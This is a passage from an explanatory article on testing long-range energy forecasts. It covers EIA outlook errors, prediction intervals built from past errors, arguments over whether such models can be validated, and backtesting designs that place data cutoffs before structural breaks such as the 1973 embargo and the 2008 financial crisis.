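The clearest result from Kaack and colleagues is that the range between EIA's highest and lowest scenarios contained the actual value only 14% of the time. Anyone who had used that range as a 68% interval would have been wrong far more often than expected. The scenarios are close together because EIA usually changes only one or a few assumptions at a time. Even when Kaack and colleagues generously treated the distance to the furthest scenario as one standard deviation, the best statistical method scored better for all 18 quantities. The improvement was statistically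 significant for all except petroleum consumption.

These significance tests treat up to 11 overlapping outcomes at each horizon as independent, so the reported 95% confidence is too high. The team assumed that the correlation between outcomes was negligible, although their charts show that errors at long horizons are strongly correlated from one outlook to the next. But coverage of 14% is so low that the conclusion about scenarios probably still holds.

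They also published the standard deviations needed to build the intervals, and EIA's 2022 review contains a similar table. For US total energy consumption, the standard deviation at 12 years is 10.8%, so a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations, or 17.8%, on each side. Errors are relative to the actual value, so the user divides the projection by one plus or minus the error. A projection of 100 gives a range from 100/1.178 to 100/0.822, or about 85 to 122. For the oil price in constant dollars, the standard deviation of the log errors is 0.874. The 90% interval for a projected price of $100 runs from about $24 to $421, which is wide enough to make the projection almost useless for planning.

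### The Chalmers study of short-term forecasts

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Energy Forecasting* (Agovic, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, applied the same four methods to EIA's monthly Short-Term Energy Outlook. It used 245 monthly reports from 2004 to 2024, covering 17 quantities up to 24 months ahead. The ranking was almost the reverse of the one for the annual outlook. Using past errors unmodified gave the lowest CRPS for 16 of the 17 quantities, including one tie, and a normal distribution never had the lowest outright.

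Agovic attributes this to the shape of the errors. Monthly electricity prices occasionally jump to several times their usual level, and EIA's forecasts almost never anticipate these jumps. A symmetrical bell curve gives them too low a probability, while a collection of past errors includes them. The method based on past changes did especially badly on solar capacity, with a CRPS four times that of the best method. Solar capacity had been growing so fast that its past changes implied very large uncertainty, although EIA's short-term forecasts were fairly close.

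However, the thesis does not describe holding back any years for the test. If it used the same errors to build and score the distributions, the nonparametric method had a built-in advantage, because no distribution can have a lower average CRPS on a set of errors than the distribution of those errors. The centred version did better in a few cases, which should not happen if the two sets of errors were identical, so the scoring may have differed. The result is still weaker evidence than a test on later years would be.

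Each ranking could be right for its own horizons. Annual averages smooth out price spikes, and one outlook a year gives few errors for estimating the shape of a distribution. At 12 years, Kaack and colleagues had 19 overlapping errors for each quantity, while the monthly outlook provides up to 245 at short horizons. Estimating one standard deviation takes much less data than estimating the chance of a rare event. A 25-year projection is much closer to the annual case, so the simpler method is probably the better choice.

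### When the errors change

The main condition for building intervals from past errors is that the forecaster keeps making the same kind of errors. Lee and Scholtes prove that, given enough data, such intervals have the right coverage even if the forecasting model is wrong. They assume that the process behind the data is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time, and that every forecast uses the same amount of past data. With an expanding window, later forecasts use more data and tend to have smaller errors, so the early errors are not a fair sample of future ones.

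EIA's record does not meet these conditions, since the agency revises its model every year and energy markets change. In the short-term outlook, for example, year-ahead forecasts of US oil production were 8.7% too high on average before August 2008 and 3.1% too low afterwards. Agovic finds that the forecasts look almost unbiased over the whole period because the errors offset each other. An interval built from the errors up to 2008 would have been centred too low just as shale oil production took off. In the annual outlook, EIA overestimated coal prices for many years and then underestimated them for many more, so the errors form two clusters with few in between.

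To see how the method performs with limited data, Lee and Scholtes simulated series of 120 values. They built 80% intervals from a formula and from past errors, using 30 values for each forecast, and checked the coverage over 1,000 simulated series:

| Forecaster's mistake | Formula, 1 step ahead | Formula, 10 steps ahead | Past errors, 1 step ahead | Past errors, 10 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
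| None | 78.7% | 74.0% | 79.2% | 73.6% |
| Assumes shocks fade, but they last | 78.3% | 67.5% | 78.8% | 72.8% |
| Assumes shocks last, but they fade | 79.6% | 91.6% | 79.7% | 76.8% |
| Adds a constant bias | 59.5% | 68.7% | 79.3% | 74.7% |

The rows on shocks are the most relevant to long-range energy projections, because forecasters often cannot tell whether shocks will last. Misjudging this hardly affects coverage one step ahead. Ten steps ahead, the formula's intervals cover 67.5% or 91.6% of outcomes, depending on which way the forecaster was wrong, while intervals built from past errors cover between 72.8% and 76.8%. This is a good reason to use past errors whenever there is a reasonable number of them.

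But the coverage of those intervals also falls with the horizon, even when the forecaster makes no mistake. Lee and Scholtes consider the method fairly robust for up to ten steps ahead with more than 120 observations, which in annual data means more than 120 years of history for a ten-year forecast. An annual series from 1965 to 2025 has only 61 values, and a projection from 2025 to 2050 looks 25 steps ahead.

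### Intervals that run to 2050

At a horizon of 25 years, past forecast errors are equivalent to at most two independent errors, and a standard deviation estimated from two errors is very unreliable. If a user treats it as exact and multiplies it by 1.645 to get a 90% interval, that interval will contain the outcome only about 76% of the time. The correct multiplier for two independent errors is 2.92, which makes the interval almost 1.8 times as wide. Even the wider interval does not account for the possibility that the next 25 years will differ from the past.

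Pooling errors from many series, as in the tests on technology costs, helps only to the extent that the series don't share the same shocks. Another option is to extrapolate the growth of errors beyond the horizons with data. In Kaack and colleagues' table for US total energy consumption, the standard deviation of the errors rises from 6.0% at six years to 10.8% at 12. If errors grew only with the square root of the horizon, as they would with lasting shocks and a known growth rate, the 25-year figure would be about 16%. If they kept growing as fast as they did between six and 12 years, it would be about 20%. The corresponding 90% intervals around a projection of 100 are roughly 80 to 135 and 75 to 149. No holdout test has checked either interval at that horizon, but the reader can see which assumption produced each one.

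Intervals from a fitted curve can look much more precise. *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century* (Modis, 2024) fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling, to world energy consumption from 1860 to 2020. Its forecast for 2050 is 773 exajoules, with a 90% range of about 709 to 819 (−8.3% to +5.9%). Modis writes that future values should fall inside this range nine times out of ten.

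The band comes from an earlier simulation study of how accurately a logistic curve can be fitted to incomplete data. By 2020 the data covered 62% of the curve, which leaves an uncertainty of ±14% in the ceiling and ±6 years in the midpoint of 2005. These ranges assume that energy use follows a single logistic curve and don't account for the possibility that it follows something else. Modis notes that the data fluctuate around the line and could also fit two or three smaller logistic curves, but prefers a single one for its long-term reliability.

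The range of 709 to 819 exajoules implies that energy use will grow by an average of 0.6% to 1.1% a year from 2022 to 2050, which is a very narrow range for a 28-year forecast. With lasting yearly shocks of 2%, the typical error after 28 years would be more than 10%, even if the forecaster knew the underlying growth rate exactly. The band is also much narrower than the ranges extrapolated from EIA's errors. Some of this difference is reasonable because errors in different countries partly cancel in a world total, but the fit doesn't show how much. A more informative check would be to fit the curve to data up to 1980, 1990 and 2000, calculate the same 90% bands, and count how many of the later values fell inside them.

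The paper contains one long test of a related method, with discouraging results. In 1977 Cesare Marchetti used logistic curves to describe how coal, oil, gas and other sources replace one another in the world's energy supply. The curves matched more than a century of data, and when the shares started to depart from them, supporters of the method expected the deviations to disappear. Modis extends the comparison to 2020 and concludes that the old picture is no longer valid. His new version groups coal with oil. It fits the lines for that group and for nuclear power to the nine years from 2012 to 2020, then extends them 30 years. It gives no intervals for individual energy sources, because Modis considers the uncertainty in their shares impossible to quantify reliably.

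## Testing for changes that the past data do not contain

Holdout scores and intervals built from past errors are evidence about 2050 only if energy use keeps changing in roughly the ways it has before. Some researchers argue that these patterns of change never last long enough, and that no test, however careful, can validate a 25-year energy forecast.

### Hodges and Dewar's four conditions

In 1992 James Hodges and James Dewar of RAND, a US research organisation, asked when anyone could validate a model, meaning show that its predictions deserve high confidence. They decided that the situation being modelled has to meet four conditions:

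1. People can observe and measure it.
2. Its structure stays constant over time.
3. It stays constant when conditions outside the model vary.
4. It provides enough accurate data to test predictions.

Satellite orbits meet all four conditions, which is why satellite positioning works. In *What Can History Teach Us?*, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) concluded that long-range energy forecasts fail conditions 2 and 3. For decades before 1973, US energy use rose in step with GDP. After that year's oil embargo, people and companies began to use energy more efficiently and the relationship broke down, so the structure had changed. The models also did not account for the embargo itself.

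DeCarolis, Hunter and Sreepathi (2020), in *The Case for Repeatable Analysis with Energy Economy Optimization Models*, think condition 1 also fails, because checking a 30-year projection takes 30 years, by which time it is useless for planning. A backtest partly avoids this wait by starting from a past cutoff. Neither paper disputes condition 4, but it also looks doubtful at a 25-year horizon, since most energy series are long enough for little more than one independent test of that length.

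The conditions are also a matter of degree. US nuclear generation barely changed for 15 years, and a forecaster could have treated its structure as constant over that period with little harm. Structure is much less likely to stay constant for 25 years than for five.

### Forecasts of US energy use in 2000

The main evidence that Craig and colleagues offer is a chart. In 1979 the US Department of Energy published a summary of dozens of forecasts of the country's energy use in 2000. Craig and colleagues added the actual figure, 105 exajoules, and it falls at the very bottom of the range. (An exajoule is about 0.95 quadrillion Btu.)

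The table shows some individual forecasts for 2000. The last two rows come from Joskow's *Energy Policies and Their Consequences After 25 Years* (2003), which compares them with an actual figure of 99 quadrillion Btu. The errors in the other rows are relative to the 103 exajoules that Craig and colleagues give in their text.

| Forecast | Year published | Projected use in 2000 (exajoules) | Error |
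|---|---|---|---|
| *Resources in America's Future* | 1963 | 141 | +37% |
| US government, before the embargo | 1972 | 201 | +95% |
| US government, revised | 1975 | 172 | +67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, two economists | 1979 | 168 | +63% |
| Resources for the Future | 1979 | 120 | +15% |
| Ford Foundation | 1979 | 127 | about +20% |

The 1963 forecast was much better than the 1972 one, although it looked nine years further ahead. Energy use grew faster in the 1960s than the 1963 study had expected. In 1972 the government's forecasters extended the recent trend of 3.6% a year, just before growth slowed. That growth rate implies that the country used about 75 exajoules in 1972, so a persistence forecast would have been 27% too low, a log error of −0.32, compared with +0.67 for the government's forecast.

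The 1963 study was also almost exactly right for 1980, so a reviewer that year would have judged it an excellent 20-year projection. But its growth rate was too low before the embargo and too high afterwards, and the two errors cancelled.

Joskow found that errors cancelled in a similar way in the two better forecasts from 1979. These forecasts were only 15% to 20% too high on the level of energy use, but 60% to 80% too high on its growth since 1976. The Resources for the Future study projected 47.4 quadrillion Btu for industry, which used 32.6, and 15.6 for transport, which used 26.7, though part of the transport gap comes from a difference in definitions. The sector errors add up to 37 quadrillion Btu if their signs are ignored, but the error in the total was only 15. The study had assumed that manufacturing would grow faster than GDP, but manufacturing's share of GDP fell from 22.5% to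 15.8%.

Craig and colleagues' chart is weaker evidence than it seems, because dozens of forecasts for one country and one year amount to little more than one trial. It also doesn't show that the errors were unavoidable, since many of the forecasts were made after the embargo, when energy use had already started to depart from its old path. Hudson and Jorgenson had roughly the right energy prices for 2000, so most of their error must have come from how their model responded to prices or from changes it left out. The errors in the chart therefore reflect both an embargo that nobody could have dated in advance and a slow response to it.

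### Forecasts that change behaviour

A forecast can also fail because people act on it. Suppose an agency projects that electricity demand will grow from 100 to 160 over 25 years. In response, the government tightens efficiency standards for appliances, and demand reaches only 130. A reviewer would score the projection as 23% too high, although it might have been right without the new standards. Craig and colleagues argue that a forecast that fails in this way has succeeded, because its purpose was to help people avoid a problem.

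Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. In the 1970s the California Energy Commission expected growth in electricity demand to slow, partly because nearly every home in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning. The analysis behind this forecast informed state and later federal law, which reduced demand further, and utilities cancelled orders for many power plants. A reviewer would count the forecast as accurate, but it was accurate partly because it had helped reduce demand.

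No backtest can correct for a forecast's influence on events, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the forecast. A forecaster could also claim such influence to excuse any overestimate of demand, so a reviewer should ask for evidence, such as an official document that cites the forecast as the reason for a policy. Later interviews found that some forecasts from the 1970s influenced policy. But the embargo and high prices gave people strong reasons to save energy regardless of the forecasts. Influence can also hardly explain why EIA's projections of solar power were too low.

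### What a test can still do

Kaack and colleagues accept much of the sceptics' case. They call their sample of about 30 EIA outlooks very small and warn that the energy system may change in ways that make their results useless for future data. They still tested their methods on later years because they saw "no viable alternative" and thought that even a small sample could be informative. Kell and colleagues likewise call real-world observations the ultimate gold standard for testing a model.

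The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they mean different things by a successful test. Oreskes et al. (1994) argue that one can demonstrate a proposition's truth only in a closed system. An energy system is open to wars, inventions and elections. A good score can come from cancelling errors, as in 1980, but a bad score is still informative. The National Academies' *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007) reports the view that people can invalidate a complex model but never truly validate it, and prefers the word "evaluation" for comparing models with observations.

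Sceptics of long-range projections also rely on backtests. Craig and colleagues' chart is a retrospective review, and Elder and colleagues cite several such reviews when they argue that people have given energy models' projections too much authority. This part of their case would fail if backtests were worthless.

Elder and colleagues want modellers to use energy models to explain instead of to predict. In their example, a model projects 20% to 50% more onshore wind capacity when a policy protects investors from risk. Modellers usually report that the policy would increase capacity by that amount. Elder and colleagues would instead report that the policy increases capacity because lower risk reduces interest rates, which makes wind farms cheaper to finance. Modellers should then try to disprove this explanation by looking for bugs, changing the inputs and building the model differently. Other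 people can test it without the model and without waiting until 2050, for instance by comparing the interest rates that wind developers pay in countries with and without such a policy.

They also give a mathematical reason to distrust central projections. Suppose a projection depends on independent, normally distributed inputs. With 15 inputs, there is about an even chance that at least one will end up more than two standard deviations from its expected value. With 250, there is about an even chance of a deviation of more than three. The calculation exaggerates the problem for real models, because many inputs are correlated or hardly affect the result, as Elder and colleagues acknowledge. But it suggests that forecasters should expect some surprise, even though each particular one is unlikely.

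Explanations are a good basis for choosing between policies, but they are not enough for someone who has to decide how large a pipeline to build. "Cheap gas displaces coal" was a sound explanation in 2005, but a coal company could not have used it to predict that US coal generation would fall by more than half by 2020 without also knowing how cheap gas would become. Kaack and colleagues' approach at least gives the investor an estimate of how large past errors have been. Hodges (1991) takes a middle position in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, arguing that even models nobody can adequately validate, such as those of combat, have legitimate uses. Craig and colleagues list seven uses for long-range energy forecasts, which include training people and finding the limits of what is possible but not predicting the future accurately.

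### What broke EIA's projections

EIA's retrospective of March 2026 gives the agency's own account of what went wrong in its outlooks since 2005:

| Development | Period | Effect on EIA's projections |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper and more productive shale gas wells | From about 2008 | Gas production and use too low; gas prices and imports too high |
| Shale oil, and the end of limits on crude exports in 2015 | From the early 2010s | Oil production too low; net imports too high |
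| Coal plants closing because of cheap gas and, later, regulation | Mostly after 2010 | Coal use and production too high |
| Cheaper wind and solar power, and repeated extension of tax credits | From the 2010s | Wind and solar generation too low |
| The financial crisis and slower growth after it | From 2008 | Total energy use too high |
| The pandemic | 2020–2021 | Total energy use too high, especially in transport |

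The developments in the table are not independent, since shale gas also drove much of coal's decline. They also differ in how well a forecaster could have prepared for them. Recessions happen every decade or so, and only the date is unknown. Congress had extended the tax credits several times, so a forecaster could have tried assuming another extension. But the production data before 2008 did not show how productive shale wells would become.

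EIA's other cases did not cover these changes well, and in some years gas production exceeded even the High Oil and Gas Supply case. Actual oil production generally fell between the low and high supply cases, but the high case still underestimated how quickly production would grow and net imports would fall. For coal, many of the High Economic Growth cases were further from the outcome than the Reference case, because EIA's model met the extra demand partly with coal.

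Electricity prices stayed close to the Reference case. EIA attributes this to cheap gas and cheaper-than-expected renewables, which offset higher spending on equipment and regulation. This is another projection that was accurate partly because errors cancelled.

### Outlooks before and after a policy reversal

In June 2026 the climate scientist Andrew Dessler plotted every EIA outlook for US electricity since 2008 against the outcomes. In 2008 EIA expected coal generation to rise, but it was about to fall. According to Dessler, EIA did not project a long-term decline until 2023, after 15 years of falling output. Slow updating is a separate fault from failing to foresee shale gas. A backtest can measure slow updating by using data cutoffs a few years after a break in the trend.

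Dessler also compares recent outlooks with one another. The 2023 and 2025 editions include the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 law that expanded support for clean energy, and the 2026 edition includes its partial repeal. Projections for all the main sources of electricity differ sharply between these editions. Dessler treats the difference as an estimate of how much politics affects the projections and argues that nobody can confidently predict future elections.

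This comparison is useful, but it does not isolate the effect of policy, because EIA also changed its model and data between the editions. The 2026 baseline also reverses only part of the earlier policy, since it keeps the 2024 limits on emissions from power plants and vehicles. The cases within EIA's 2026 outlook are a better guide to the effect of a single policy because they use the same model and data. In those cases, coal's projected share of generation in 2050 is less than 1% with the power plant rules and about 5% without them.

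The reversal also shows the danger of correcting for past errors. A forecaster who saw EIA's wind and solar projections fall short whenever Congress renewed the tax credits might have assumed that Congress would always renew them. But in 2025 Congress ended the credits for electric cars and chargers early.

Dessler concludes that long-term forecasts usually overestimate the cost of switching to clean energy. This is true of solar panels, wind and batteries, but not of every clean technology. The cost of nuclear power, for example, did not fall as the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted in 1962. Elder and colleagues say that models may also have treated biofuels, hydrogen and carbon capture too optimistically.

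### Data-centre demand in the 2026 outlook

US electricity use was almost flat for 15 years but has grown by 2.1% a year over the last five, partly because of data centres. A backtest ending in 2020 would therefore tend to favour a persistence forecast, even though the flat demand that made persistence accurate was ending.

EIA's 2026 outlook assumes that the number of servers for artificial intelligence grows exponentially until at least 2040, while computing becomes more efficient. In the High Electricity Demand case, the exponential growth continues to 2050 and efficiency improves only at its historical rate. Data-centre servers then use 818 billion kilowatt-hours in 2050, which is over 16 times the 2020 figure and 84% more than the roughly 445 billion implied for the baseline. Server demand would grow by an average of about 10% a year from 2020 in the high case and 7.5% in the baseline,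 so about two percentage points of annual growth account for the whole difference. The few years of rapid growth in these servers cannot settle which rate is right for the next 25 years.

None of the 11 cases in EIA's outlook is built around server growth stalling in the 2030s, although the high and low economic growth cases affect data centres slightly. Long exponential trends do end. In the 1960s the engineer Chauncey Starr noted that the share of US energy going into electricity generation had grown by 2.6% a year for decades. Continuing that trend gave 50% by 2000, but the actual figure was 33%. EIA projects that electric vehicles and data-centre servers together will account for 50% to 80% of the growth in electricity demand to 2050. Someone who uses the outlook to plan power plants could add their own low case, with server demand levelling off in 2030.

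### Placing cutoffs before known breaks

An ordinary rolling-origin test includes breaks only by accident, and most of its short-horizon forecasts contain none. Suppose the series runs from 1965 to 2025, each forecast has at least 20 years of training data, and 2008 and 2020 count as break years. Only ten of the 37 five-year forecasts then include a break, while all 17 of the 25-year forecasts include 2008. The average result for five-year forecasts therefore mostly describes calm periods, and no 25-year forecast can be tested on a period without a break.

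Breaks are common enough that a forecaster should expect at least one in 25 years. Counting 1973, 1979, 2008 and 2020 as break years gives four in 61 years. If breaks arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one is about 28% over five years and 81% over 25. Choosing the four years with hindsight makes this a crude estimate of the rate, but a projection to 2050 that assumes no break still assumes something unusual.

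A tester can include breaks deliberately:

1. List the breaks before running the method, using outside evidence such as the date of an embargo or a financial crisis. Choosing the years in which the method did badly would make the result circular.
2. Place a cutoff in the last full year before each break. For the oil embargo that is 1972, and for the financial crisis it is 2007.
3. Add cutoffs two and five years after each break, to see how quickly the method adapts.
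4. Score each forecast as far ahead as the data allow. For a 2007 cutoff, that is 18 years so far.
5. Score the forecasts with a break in the forecast period separately from the others, at each horizon, and do the same for a persistence forecast.
6. Report the worst result beside the average, with its cutoff year.

Suppose a method's average error is 4% in the 27 calm five-year periods and 12% in the ten with a break. The overall average is 6.2%, which describes neither group well. If the worst error was 20%, from the 2007 cutoff, a utility deciding how much spare capacity to keep would need that figure more than the 6.2%. Averaging forecasts from cutoffs chosen to precede breaks gives a deliberately pessimistic result, so it should not replace the ordinary average as an estimate of typical error.

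Many series don't go back far enough for the early cutoffs. With a cutoff of 1972, a series that starts in 1965 has only eight years of training data. The tester can use a longer series where one exists, or accept a shorter training period at every cutoff.

Future errors can be larger than the worst error in a holdout test. A forecaster testing trend extrapolation in 1972 on the previous two decades would probably have found no large errors, because energy use had grown at a similar rate throughout. Forecasters can also test a change that the record does not contain, for instance by halving the growth rate from the tenth year, and see whether the decision based on the forecast would change. In the 1960s, planners at Shell described futures in which a few oil-producing countries gained much more power over the market. They did not predict the date of the 1973 oil embargo, but Craig and colleagues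 report that the exercise helped the company respond to it more readily.

Choosing a method because it did well through past breaks is also risky. The 1973 oil embargo, the financial crisis and the pandemic all reduced energy demand, so a method may have done well through all three only because it projects slow growth. If data centres cause the next break, demand will be higher than expected, and that method could be the worst choice.
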